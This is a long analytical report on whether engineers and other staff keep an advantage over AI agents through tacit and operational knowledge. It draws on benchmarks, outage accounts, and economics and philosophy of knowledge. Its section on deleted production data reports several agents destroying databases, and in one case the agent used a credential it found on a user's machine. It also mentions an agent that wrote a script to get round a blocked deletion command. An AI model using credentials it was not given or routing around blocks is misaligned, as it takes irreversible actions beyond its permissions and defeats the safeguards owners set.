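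OpenAI says SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out how a program operates from the finished program alone, without its source code. Despite its name, the test has nothing to do with site reliability. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. This skill might help with an old program whose source code is lost, but the score doesn't show whether Astra can diagnose an outage.

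The perfect scores show that agents can diagnose many common faults from live data, so people are unlikely to keep an advantage in that part of the work. But the tests leave out most of what a long-serving engineer knows. Someone introduced each fault shortly before the agent started, so undoing a strange setting is usually the right repair. In a system that has run for ten years, a strange setting may be there for a reason, like the "deprecated" values in Meta's data pipeline. Also, no customers depend on the test systems, and nobody has to approve a repair.

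Agents may have an advantage in these tests that they wouldn't have with a company's private systems. Much of the software in SREGym is public, as is the shop in ORCA-Bench, so models may have read the code and documentation in training. SREGym and ITBench-AA also don't compare agents with engineers, so we can't tell from their scores how large people's advantage was to begin with.

Rachleff and colleagues distinguish finding faults in "contained systems" from working in a real company, where an agent also has to know where the relevant code is and how to search the company's data. They say a capable agent could in theory work out much of this anew each time, but that doing so during an outage would be too slow and expensive. Devin Oncall therefore keeps notes between incidents. If they are right, an insider would keep an advantage in an emergency even over an agent that could eventually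 discover everything the insider knew.

### Anthropic's and Google's own outages

At a conference in London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described using Claude in real outages. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he rates Claude as superhuman at collecting evidence but unreliable at interpreting it.

His example of the first is from New Year's Eve, when requests to one of Anthropic's models were failing and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images and noticed that every failing request it examined contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period from the same template. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug and wouldn't have woken the team that deals with abuse. Claude did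 start with some context. Palcuie had written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and another file described the company's main data tables.

Claude did worse when a cache failed. While a model writes a reply, the servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process all the text again for each new word. If they lose the cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many prompts, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude said that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding the explanation to its project file helped with this failure, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in many others.

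Palcuie says a new engineer would make the same mistake, but he recognises the pattern because he has seen it many times in the past year. His familiarity is a real advantage, but it took about a year to acquire, and the part about the cache was passed on in a few lines of text. Some of the other things he says Claude doesn't know, such as why a team never tested its backup database, would be harder to write down. In another incident, the agent more than made up for a colleague's inexperience: the colleague, who had been on the team for two or three months, gave the logs to Claude and had the cause before Palcuie had finished reading two pages.

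By September, Anthropic was describing Claude as the first responder for failures in its build and test systems, which check and assemble new code before release. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude finishes its first analysis within 14 minutes in about half of incidents, and in the quickest cases it identifies the root cause in four minutes or less. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting someone had switched on that morning and said it was safe to switch off. A person switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were running again.

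In this system, Claude also records the cause, the repair and any lesson from each incident in a file, which it reads before the next investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into Claude's standing instructions. An engineer produced one 617-line guide by working through an incident with Claude and then having it write down the steps. In one of its entries, Claude criticises that engineer for trusting a configuration file before looking at the measurements.

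The article doesn't show that Claude overcame Palcuie's objections within six months. It concerns a different system, where a failure usually delays Anthropic's engineers rather than its customers, and it promotes a product. It gives no figure for how often Claude's first analysis is right, though it says that this analysis is sometimes wrong and that human experience still matters. The most common repair is a code change that Claude proposes and the on-call engineer reviews and releases.

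Google gives more detail about what its agents may do alone. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and chooses a repair. It carries out repairs by itself in minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, it hands the incident and all its findings to an engineer. Google has used it in thousands of incidents but gives no overall success rate.

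Google does have figures for tools that only advise people. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident shortened the average time to restore service by 10%. Dashboards that an AI system assembles for each incident shortened it by about 44% for the kinds of incident they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether the second figure also comes from a controlled comparison.

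Google uses records of past incidents to guide and test its agents. One system reconstructs what engineers did during an outage from their chat messages, notes and commands, including the hypotheses they considered. When an engineer reports that an outage is under control, the software suggests what the repair was, and the engineer confirms or corrects it. Engineers therefore pass on some of their experience by doing their jobs, but reasons that nobody types go unrecorded. Google also tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. It has not published the scores, which would measure operational context much better than tests with injected faults do.

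These accounts complicate the idea that people have an advantage because agents learn about changes later, which would make agents worst on the most recent changes. Palcuie finds Claude very quick at checking what changed just before an incident, because Anthropic keeps a list of important changes. He has trouble following so many by hand. Claude does worse on old decisions whose reasons nobody recorded. Google expects agents to multiply the number of code changes, so rolling back to yesterday's version could remove dozens of other people's changes, including security fixes. People may then need an agent's help to keep up with deployment state.

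John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies incidents, are more cautious. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Long recommends limiting agents to read-only access during an outage, because any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. Allspaw asks what an AI system leaves out when it summarises an incident, since every timeline reflects someone's judgment about which events matter.

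Long also points to a kind of context that none of the benchmarks test. Engineers know how far to trust each other. They give more weight to a colleague who has known the system for five years than to a new hire, and more to someone who speaks only when sure than to someone who is "often wrong, never in doubt". She puts AI in the last group and finds that checking its long explanations takes much more effort than judging a colleague's short remark. This is an opinion based on experience, not a measurement, and engineers may learn to judge agents too. Palcuie's team already has Claude mark uncertain statements in its incident reports so that a person can check them. (He also worries that engineers will lose their skills if agents handle the easy incidents.)

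### Three cases of deleted production data

In three cases from 2026, an agent deleted production data. Such a loss may be permanent, whereas a wrong diagnosis usually just wastes time. Judging whether operational context would have prevented the deletions requires separating what the agent didn't know from what it had permission to do and what it failed to ask.

The first is the loss of Alexey Grigorev's course platform, after his agent swapped in an old Terraform state file. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he had told the agent not to touch production, to delete only the new resources, and to show him a list first. Later the agent suggested using Terraform to delete everything at once instead of item by item, and he agreed. In his earlier written account, the agent announced this step and he didn't stop it. Neither account mentions a second list of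 what the command would now delete.

The agent was missing one fact, that the state file now described the live platform. It could have learned this by reading the file, which it had unpacked itself. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap, so the agent was better placed to know than he was. Its permissions made the mistake much worse. He was running it in a mode that skips requests for approval, and a single state file covered both his test and production systems. Grigorev did agree to the command when the agent proposed it, but the agent hadn't given him the information he needed to judge it.

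A new employee could have made the same error, especially after the boss had approved the command, though a careful one would have checked the list of resources first. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, says he would never have unpacked that file and run the command by hand, because he knows exactly what it does. Knowing this takes general knowledge of Terraform and a memory of the previous few minutes, not years in a particular company. Grigorev himself did not know that deleting the database would also delete its automatic backups.

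The second case is PocketOS, the rental management platform. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that the deletion happened on 24 April 2026, while the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, the storage that held the data. Railway later recovered all of it.

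Here the agent didn't know which environment the volume belonged to. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent later said that it had assumed the wrong environment and guessed instead of checking. A model's explanation of its own mistake isn't reliable evidence of what went on inside it, but this one fits the events. The token's permissions were also far too broad. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could undo it within 48 hours, but a deletion by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs.

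A new employee could easily have confused the two environments. But they would probably have used the dashboard, where the mistake was reversible, and many would have asked before using a token they found on someone's machine. The agent's failure to ask therefore mattered more here than its ignorance of the company. An ordinary rule against using credentials it hadn't been given would have prevented the deletion, even if the agent knew nothing about PocketOS.

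Less is known about the third case, which Antipov (2026) describes in a Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the quotation means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions. A new employee could obviously make the same mistake, so most companies would want to limit a newcomer's access too.

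In the first two cases, the agent could have looked up the fact it needed, so neither is good evidence that people who have spent years in a company have a durable advantage. Both agents acted on guesses, with permissions that nobody should have given them. Experienced people have made similar mistakes, as when Atlassian's engineers deleted 883 customer sites. The three cases also don't show whether agents delete data more often than people do, because nobody has counted how often either group does so or how many deletions go well.

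The claims_old database would be a harder test, because an agent that searched the records and asked the IT manager still wouldn't learn about the head of legal's request. Deleting the database might also attract less attention than a website outage would, because months could pass before anyone needed the data. Publicly reported incidents may therefore underrepresent the cases where an insider's knowledge matters most.

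Newer models may be better at knowing when to stop and ask. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra makes reasonable assumptions about routine matters but waits for the user's answer before consequential decisions. On OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour, Astra scored 2.4% (lower is better), compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports fewer potentially destructive actions, including data loss, but a later note warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. If the improvement carries over to real work, carelessness like that at PocketOS should become rarer. Astra would still have to recognise that deleting an apparently unused database is consequential, and know whom to ask.

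Companies can also limit the damage without making agents better informed. Google doesn't let agents use their developers' standing credentials, and it requires any tool an agent operates to offer a trial run that shows what a command would do. Blocking individual commands is weaker protection. Grigorev describes a post about an agent that couldn't use the usual deletion command, so it wrote a small program to delete the files. He concludes that agents working on test systems should have no route to production.

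But complete separation prevents an agent from learning what is running in production. Long recommends read-only access, which avoids this problem by letting the agent investigate while a person makes the changes. The person has to know enough to reject a bad proposal. Grigorev was an expert in the tool and owned the system, but he still let his agent run the command that destroyed it.

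## Is some of this knowledge impossible to write down?

Some of this knowledge may be impossible to write down, but that matters less for agents than it seems. People could put much of what they call tacit knowledge at work into a sentence if they thought to, and a learning system can pick up some of the rest from examples, much as an apprentice does. The hardest part to learn is judging what colleagues mean and what they will accept. A single organisation may have few examples of these judgments and no record of the alternatives.

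### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cycling. People can ride for years without being able to explain how they keep their balance, or while believing a wrong explanation. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) and relies on many small movements without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). People can describe what they attend to, but often not what they rely on in this way. Switching attention to the small movements disrupts the skill, just as a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

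Recognition works the same way. The British police of the time assembled suspects' likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but witnesses recognise faces without knowing which features they go by. Polanyi also describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

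Polanyi concedes that filming a skill can reveal some of its parts and that teachers pass skills on. But he argues that instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow them, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't put into words. This argument concerns the limits of instructions and doesn't show that only a person could make the discovery.

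Polanyi's best-known version of the claim, "we can know more than we can tell", is from *The Tacit Dimension*. In 2014 the economist David Autor named it "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer has to specify every step, so computers replaced people in work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. They replaced far fewer people in management, design, cleaning and care work, where people rely on judgment or dexterity that they can't reduce to rules. This helps explain why employment grew at both ends of the pay scale and shrank in the middle.

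Autor's explanation fits software that people write rule by rule. He already saw machine learning as one way around the paradox, because a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 article in which Autor argued that generative AI could help less specialised workers do more of the work now reserved for experts.

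### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is what people acquire by taking part in the life of a group.

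Relational knowledge stays unspoken for ordinary reasons. The person who has it may be keeping it secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins calls the second reason "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge is easily mistaken for knowledge that can't be put into words, because a newcomer can get it only by spending time with the person who has it. In the 1970s Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and he later concluded that much of their tacit knowledge had been relational.

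Five pieces of operational context show how the classification works:

| What staff know | Kind | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an old server's password by hand every quarter, and no document mentions it | Relational | A sentence from that person |
| A cooling fan sounds as if it is about to fail | Somatic | A sensor, and recordings of earlier failures |
| A graph that suggests rising demand really shows a failed cache | Relational, once an engineer has worked out why | A few lines in a project file |
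| How rough a report can be before the head of department sends it back | Mostly collective | Many accepted and rejected reports, or a part in the discussions |
| When a manager's "yes" means no | Collective, with a relational part | A colleague's warning, and a sense of the office |

The last case is mixed, and Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together. A colleague could warn a newcomer that the manager never follows through on a "yes" unless she names a date. This is relational knowledge, and an agent could read it in a note. But the manager will sometimes phrase a refusal in a new way, and recognising it takes a sense of what is polite in that office, who is competing with whom, and what she can safely say in front of others.

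Collins believes that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He means that small advances on current science won't be enough, though he allows that a genius might manage it tomorrow. He also denies that machines have knowledge, because they don't share our social life. He wrote this before large language models, which have learned from a vast amount of what people have written to one another. It's debatable whether that counts as taking part in a group. In the office, though, it matters more whether the agent can tell that the manager won't approve the request.

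### The argument for a lasting advantage

The case for a lasting human advantage can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experienced staff rely partly on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can put this knowledge fully into words.
3. An agent can acquire only what someone has put into words.
4. Nobody can do the work as well without this knowledge.
5. Therefore experienced staff will keep an advantage over agents, however much models improve.

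Premise 1 is true, but it is hard to say how much of their knowledge is tacit in a sense that would support the conclusion. One way to find out is to ask people questions and see what their answers leave out. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) describes an agent that interviews employees about a table of data. The agent starts with only the table's name and column headings. After each answer, it rewrites its description of the table, scores it out of ten, looks for gaps and decides whom to ask next. In 864 simulations, it recovered 94.9% of the full knowledge about the tables. But language models played the employees, and each fact was a statement about a column that the simulated employee could repeat. The experiment therefore tests only relational knowledge, and it doesn't include real colleagues who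 don't think to mention something.

Premise 2 is false of relational knowledge and, if Collins is right, of somatic knowledge too. It may hold for collective knowledge.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks because an agent may reach the same result in another way. A vibration sensor can warn of a failing fan without reproducing what the technician hears. The premise is more plausible for a manager's "yes", where the task is to understand what a person means. Experts' tacit habits can also be bad, in which case an agent loses nothing by lacking them.

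Premise 3 carries most of the weight, because the conclusion fails if agents can learn things that nobody has told them.

### Nonaka and Takeuchi's four conversions

In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi rejected premise 2, arguing that companies innovate by converting knowledge from one form to another. In socialisation, one person picks up tacit knowledge from another by working alongside them. Externalisation puts it into words, combination joins it with other explicit knowledge, and internalisation turns it back into skill through practice.

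Their best-known example is a home bread-making machine. The Japanese manufacturer Matsushita couldn't get its prototype to knead dough properly, so a software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described this to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and they added ribs inside the machine to imitate it.

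The organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas objected in 2003 that this misreads Polanyi. In his view, tacit knowledge is what people rely on whenever they use any statement, not a stock of statements they haven't yet expressed. Polanyi's text supports this view, since he calls all understanding tacit, including the understanding of words. The phrase "twisting stretch" therefore helps only a reader who can already picture dough. But Polanyi also thinks that taking a skill apart can deepen our understanding of it if we then put the parts back together, which is close to what Tanaka did.

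Collins accepts that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but argues that it can't judge which loaves are good enough, because that standard belongs to a community of people who eat bread. For a company using agents, this objection matters more than Tsoukas's. A modern agent can usually understand a written procedure, so the procedure doesn't have to contain everything the expert knows. But the agent may still lack the company's own standard for a finished report.

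Interest in the theory has revived with language models. Bakal draws on it to argue for packaging an organisation's knowledge for agents. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) adds generative AI to the four conversions and reports that leading Japanese companies have begun pilot projects to pass on workplace knowledge in this way.

### Learning from examples

The main reply to premise 3 is that learning systems acquire unstated rules from examples. English speakers say "a big old red car" and not "a red old big car", though few could state the rule. Language models also get the order right, though no programmer gave them the rule. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, so any regularity that helps with prediction can end up in their weights, even if no one has noticed it. The people in Polanyi's shock experiments learned in a broadly similar way, from examples and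 consequences.

A model can also learn from examples in its context window, without changing its weights. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 700 real conversations from mathematics tutoring for young children, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. For an earlier study, researchers had asked expert tutors how they would have replied instead. The researchers had also interviewed four experts and turned their answers into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for.

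Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of the conversations with both replies and told it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced an eight-step guide. They recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave them one of the guides or none, and asked each to reply to five new mistakes. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring they were.

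| Guide given to the novices | How far they scored below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| By GPT-4o, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From the interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o from the conversations, in any form | −0.09 (slightly above the experts) |

The paper's title claims too much. When GPT-4o's guide was limited to three steps, like the experts' guide, it no longer had an advantage, so the format must explain some of the difference. The benefit was also mainly in tone. Novices with GPT-4o's best guide wrote more caring replies than those with the experts' guide, but not significantly more useful ones. The second of the eight steps in GPT-4o's best guide is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Experts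 could surely have given that advice if asked for tips instead of a model of their decisions.

The comparison between GPT-4o's two guides without a step limit is better evidence for learning from examples. The guide it wrote using the conversations helped novices significantly more than the one it wrote from general knowledge. In a separate test, GPT-4o answered 122 mistakes using each guide, and the guide based on the conversations again did better. Generic advice from college websites on correcting students did about as well overall but led to less useful replies. Cho and colleagues also had eight experienced tutors rate a sample of replies. The tutors' overall ratings correlated fairly well with the model's (0.71), but their ratings of usefulness correlated less well (0.54).

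The benefit depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave broadly similar results to GPT-4o, but the extracted guides didn't improve replies with the older Claude 3 Haiku. If models get better at learning from behaviour as their general ability grows, the human advantage in this sort of knowledge isn't strictly durable.

### Experienced workers' habits in customer support

Larger studies come from customer support, where an AI assistant suggests replies to human staff. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers as their company introduced such an assistant in stages. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. An earlier version (2023) put the average gain at 14%, and the gain for novices and less skilled workers at 34%. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality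 of their work fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant, which had learned from the conversations of successful workers, spread those workers' practices to everyone else. This would explain why the best workers gained so little from it. But the researchers call their evidence suggestive, and novices may instead have benefited from quicker access to written procedures that experienced workers already knew by heart.

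Ni and colleagues ran a randomised trial in early 2024 with 5,940 support workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. About half got an AI assistant trained on the company's past chats. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which workers could send, edit or ignore.

Access to the assistant reduced the time workers took to identify a problem by 7.9% and raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. These averages include many chats in which workers ignored the suggestions. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions reduced identification time by 27.6% and raised ratings by 0.184 points. Neither access nor use changed how often customers came back within three days with the same problem, which happened after 38% of chats. The assistant seems to have passed on a faster and more pleasant way of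 handling customers without helping to solve more of their problems. Perhaps nothing more could be learned from the past chats, but many solutions also depend on sellers and refund rules that support workers don't control.

Workers rated in the top fifth before the trial did worse with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. They handled several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that using the assistant kept them away from each customer for longer. This looks more like a disrupted routine than evidence that the assistant lacked knowledge these workers had. They were also the best of a fairly new group, not veterans.

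In both studies, people still decided what to send. The results show that software can pass on some of what good workers do, but they don't show that an agent working alone would match someone with ten years at the company.

### Few examples and missing alternatives

A defender of premise 3 can reply that learning from examples works for English grammar because there are so many of them, while one organisation provides few. Suppose the manager says "yes" 50 times a year and doesn't mean five of them. After two years there are 100 examples, ten of them a false "yes", and none is labelled as false. The records show at most that some approvals never came through, which can happen for other reasons.

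Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which workers had seldom met but for which the system still had enough data. Cho and colleagues found that guides based on one to three conversations produced unstable replies, no better than the experts'. With many more conversations, the replies were consistently better than the experts', though beyond a certain number extra examples made little difference. Their findings may understate the difficulty, because GPT-4o had probably been trained on a great deal of writing about teaching before it was given any of the conversations, while nobody has published anything about this manager.

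Her staff have seen only the same ten cases. If they learn more from those cases than an agent does, it is because they hear her tone, watch the others in the meeting and ask someone about it over lunch. An agent with recordings of the meetings could use some of this, so part of the difference is access. The rest is skill at learning from very little. GPT-6 Astra's success with the invented company's old sales report suggests that models are improving at that.

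Many decisions also leave no record of the options people rejected. An engineer who studies an alert and decides to do nothing may leave the same record as one who never looked. A signed contract shows which supplier the company chose, but not that it turned down a cheaper one because of a bad experience years ago. An agent that learns only from the choices can copy them while circumstances stay the same, but it can't identify which change would make the rejected supplier the better choice.

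The tutoring study avoided this difficulty because its data paired each novice's reply with one that an expert preferred. Company records seldom contain such pairs, but AI tools are starting to create them. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a support worker who replaces an assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The software logs both versions, and the company can use the pair to train a later assistant to prefer the worker's answer. The paper also points out that repeated decisions to accept or reject suggestions reveal a worker's judgment, and that logs can expose procedures nobody ever described.

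Such logs weaken the objection for work that people do through an assistant. They don't cover what the manager decides in a corridor. They also record that a worker rejected a reply, but not necessarily why, and that reason may determine whether the hardship exception applies to the next customer. An agent could ask for the reason, and if the worker can explain it, the knowledge is relational and can be expressed.

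Workers may also choose not to explain what they know. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research showing that people hold back knowledge when they expect their employer to use it against them, and that fear of automation makes them more likely to do so. People who work through an AI assistant may have to stop using it to hold knowledge back, which is hard once the company expects them to work at the speed it allows.

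## Can one system gather what many people know?

Much of the knowledge in a company is easy to put into words but scattered among people who don't realise anyone needs it. An agent that can read the records and question the staff could probably gather more of this knowledge than any one employee has. But people may have reasons not to tell it everything, and some questions have no answer until someone with the authority makes a decision.

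### Hayek on time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that no central body can collect such knowledge. He was opposing economists who thought a planning board could run a whole economy. He granted that a board of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or where there is surplus stock. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers. Hayek also noted that we spend much of our working lives learning particular jobs after we finish our training. What we learn this way is close to what this report calls operational context.

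Hayek claims that this knowledge is scattered in incomplete and often contradictory bits, and that it changes quickly. He thinks economic problems arise only because things change, so a plan based on last month's reports is soon out of date. The reports also lose detail, because statistics lump together goods that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. He concludes that the "man on the spot" should decide.

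Hayek's 1945 paper barely touches on a further claim, that some knowledge appears only when people act. He developed it in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argues that competition brings out facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, and that nobody would hold a contest if they already knew who would win. In his view, much of what people know is an ability to notice certain conditions. They couldn't list this knowledge in advance for a government agency, and they can use it effectively only when they can tell from prices what others want.

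Prices also give the person on the spot the information they need about distant events. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

### Scattered knowledge inside a firm

Departments of a firm don't usually bid against each other. In the hypothetical insurance company, finance doesn't pay to keep the claims_old database, and a manager decides whether it stays. An engineer who refuses to restart the billing service on the last day of the month may be using knowledge that her manager lacks, so Hayek's 1968 claim that only the managers' knowledge can have any effect in an organisation is not literally true. But finance can't protect claims_old unless what it knows reaches whoever is about to delete the database.

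| Hayek's claim | In the claims_old case | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is scattered | Finance knows about the February return, and the head of legal knows about the dispute | Search more records than any employee could, and ask people |
| It changes quickly | The company may settle the dispute next week | Check again just before acting, if someone has recorded the change |
| Some of it appears only when people act | Everyone may have forgotten a rare user until the database stops responding | Switch the database off for a while and wait for complaints |

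All three claims therefore hold inside a firm, but they don't all favour people. When knowledge appears only through action, whoever acts gains it. Microsoft's engineers found forgotten users by switching servers off, and an agent could do the same.

Rules also partly substitute for prices inside firms. An engineer can follow the rule about the billing service without knowing the reason for it, much as a manufacturer can respond to the price of tin without knowing what happened at the mine. But unlike a price, which falls again when the shortage ends, a rule stays in place until someone repeals it.

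### From Lange's computer to machine learning

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when demand fell short. Three decades later he added that a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second, so the market looked like a slow calculating device from before electronics. He acknowledged that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

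Hayek wrote in 1945 that working out the best plan from known facts is only a matter of logic, but that nobody has all the facts. Faster calculation doesn't solve that problem. Similarly, in the Era by Eon tests, running code helped GPT-6 Astra apply stated rules but not find hidden facts.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a stronger case for centralising because they address how the facts reach the centre. Cameras, tills and transcripts now record much that only the person on the spot used to know, and machine learning can extract experts' habits from these records. A local shopkeeper might once have known best which stock was surplus or which customer always bought peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's analysts can now know more than the shopkeeper by using detailed sales data at headquarters.

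Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. A café's equipment is worth nothing without its manager's local knowledge. Whoever owns the equipment can bargain for a larger share of the profits, and so has more reason to put effort into the business. If no one can take the manager's knowledge from her, it is always better for her to own the equipment. If headquarters can copy what she knows, the answer depends on two numbers. λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs the equipment of both cafés together. α is the share of her productivity that she would keep if she worked without headquarters. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the equipment, and to 1/6 + α/2 if she does. Central ownership is therefore better whenever

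λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager would be half as productive alone (α = 0.5), central ownership is sure to be better when joint direction makes her effort more than 2.5 times as productive. It may also be better below that point if headquarters' effort matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less autonomy. They find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. But their model assumes that AI makes local knowledge transferable, so it can't show that AI does this. They are also writing about future AI that could do all the cognitive work people do.

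Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could flow the other way. A franchise's local procedures are often in a manual, while headquarters has the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing or managing suppliers. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only a large company could once afford, and make headquarters less necessary. The two sides disagree about who will make the decisions. Both expect AI to carry knowledge from those who have it to those who don't, so neither gives insiders much reason to expect a lasting advantage.

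### What a follower of Hayek could still say

Hayek conceded in 1968 that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were available in one place and could be entered into a computer, but he said there was no known way to gather it. A column in Khaleej Times infers that even an all-powerful language model couldn't cope with knowledge dispersed in Hayek's sense.

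The best argument for this starts from his idea that knowledge is partly an ability to notice things. The person in finance who copies figures from claims_old every February would think of the return if someone proposed deleting the database, and perhaps only then. She doesn't keep a mental list of reasons to preserve old databases, so if an agent interviewed her in June about everything she does, she might not mention the return. More sensors and better models wouldn't help, because there is nothing to collect until someone proposes the deletion.

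But an agent could itself prompt her memory by telling the finance department what it is about to delete and asking whether anyone objects. Hayek's argument therefore supports consulting the people on the spot more than leaving the work to them. It is most convincing when an agent can't tell whom to ask, or when asking everyone would take too long.

### Garicano's hierarchy of questions

The time it takes to help others is central to a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. It treats a firm as a hierarchy for getting each problem to someone who can solve it. Learning to solve a kind of problem takes effort, and asking for help takes up the helper's time even if the helper doesn't know the answer. It is therefore efficient for front-line workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who pass the rarest ones further up.

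Suppose a worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and asks a specialist about two. If each answer takes half an hour, one specialist can help eight workers in an eight-hour day. If each answer takes three minutes, the same specialist can help 80. It then makes sense to train the workers less, because teaching all 80 to solve a fairly rare problem costs far more than having one specialist who knows the answer. Knowledge therefore becomes more concentrated at the top when asking and answering questions takes less time.

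Easier learning has the opposite effect: if workers can find a solution themselves as quickly as a specialist could explain it, they pass fewer problems up. An agent makes both learning and communication easier, so Garicano's model alone isn't enough to settle the dispute between Goldfarb on one side and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on the other.

With operational context, the questions often go in the other direction. The agent may know more than anyone about databases in general, but it has to ask people about particular facts. Expertise wouldn't reveal the head of legal's request, so asking someone higher in the hierarchy doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to it. Asking takes the agent almost no effort, but answering takes people's time. If an agent asked 200 employees a question before each deletion, and each spent five minutes on it, every deletion would take nearly 17 hours of staff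 time. The colleague who has been there for eleven years is valuable partly because she knows which two people to ask. An agent could learn this from earlier answers, but it would have to keep up as people change jobs.

A system must also notice that there is something to ask. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, using teams in which one member held the decisive fact but didn't realise it mattered. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when it had all the facts. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while seven open-weight models averaged 30%. When models failed, they usually hadn't noticed that anything was missing. The teammate with the fact followed a fixed script, and no team had more than five members, so choosing whom to ask was much easier than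 in a company.

### Private assistants and shared records

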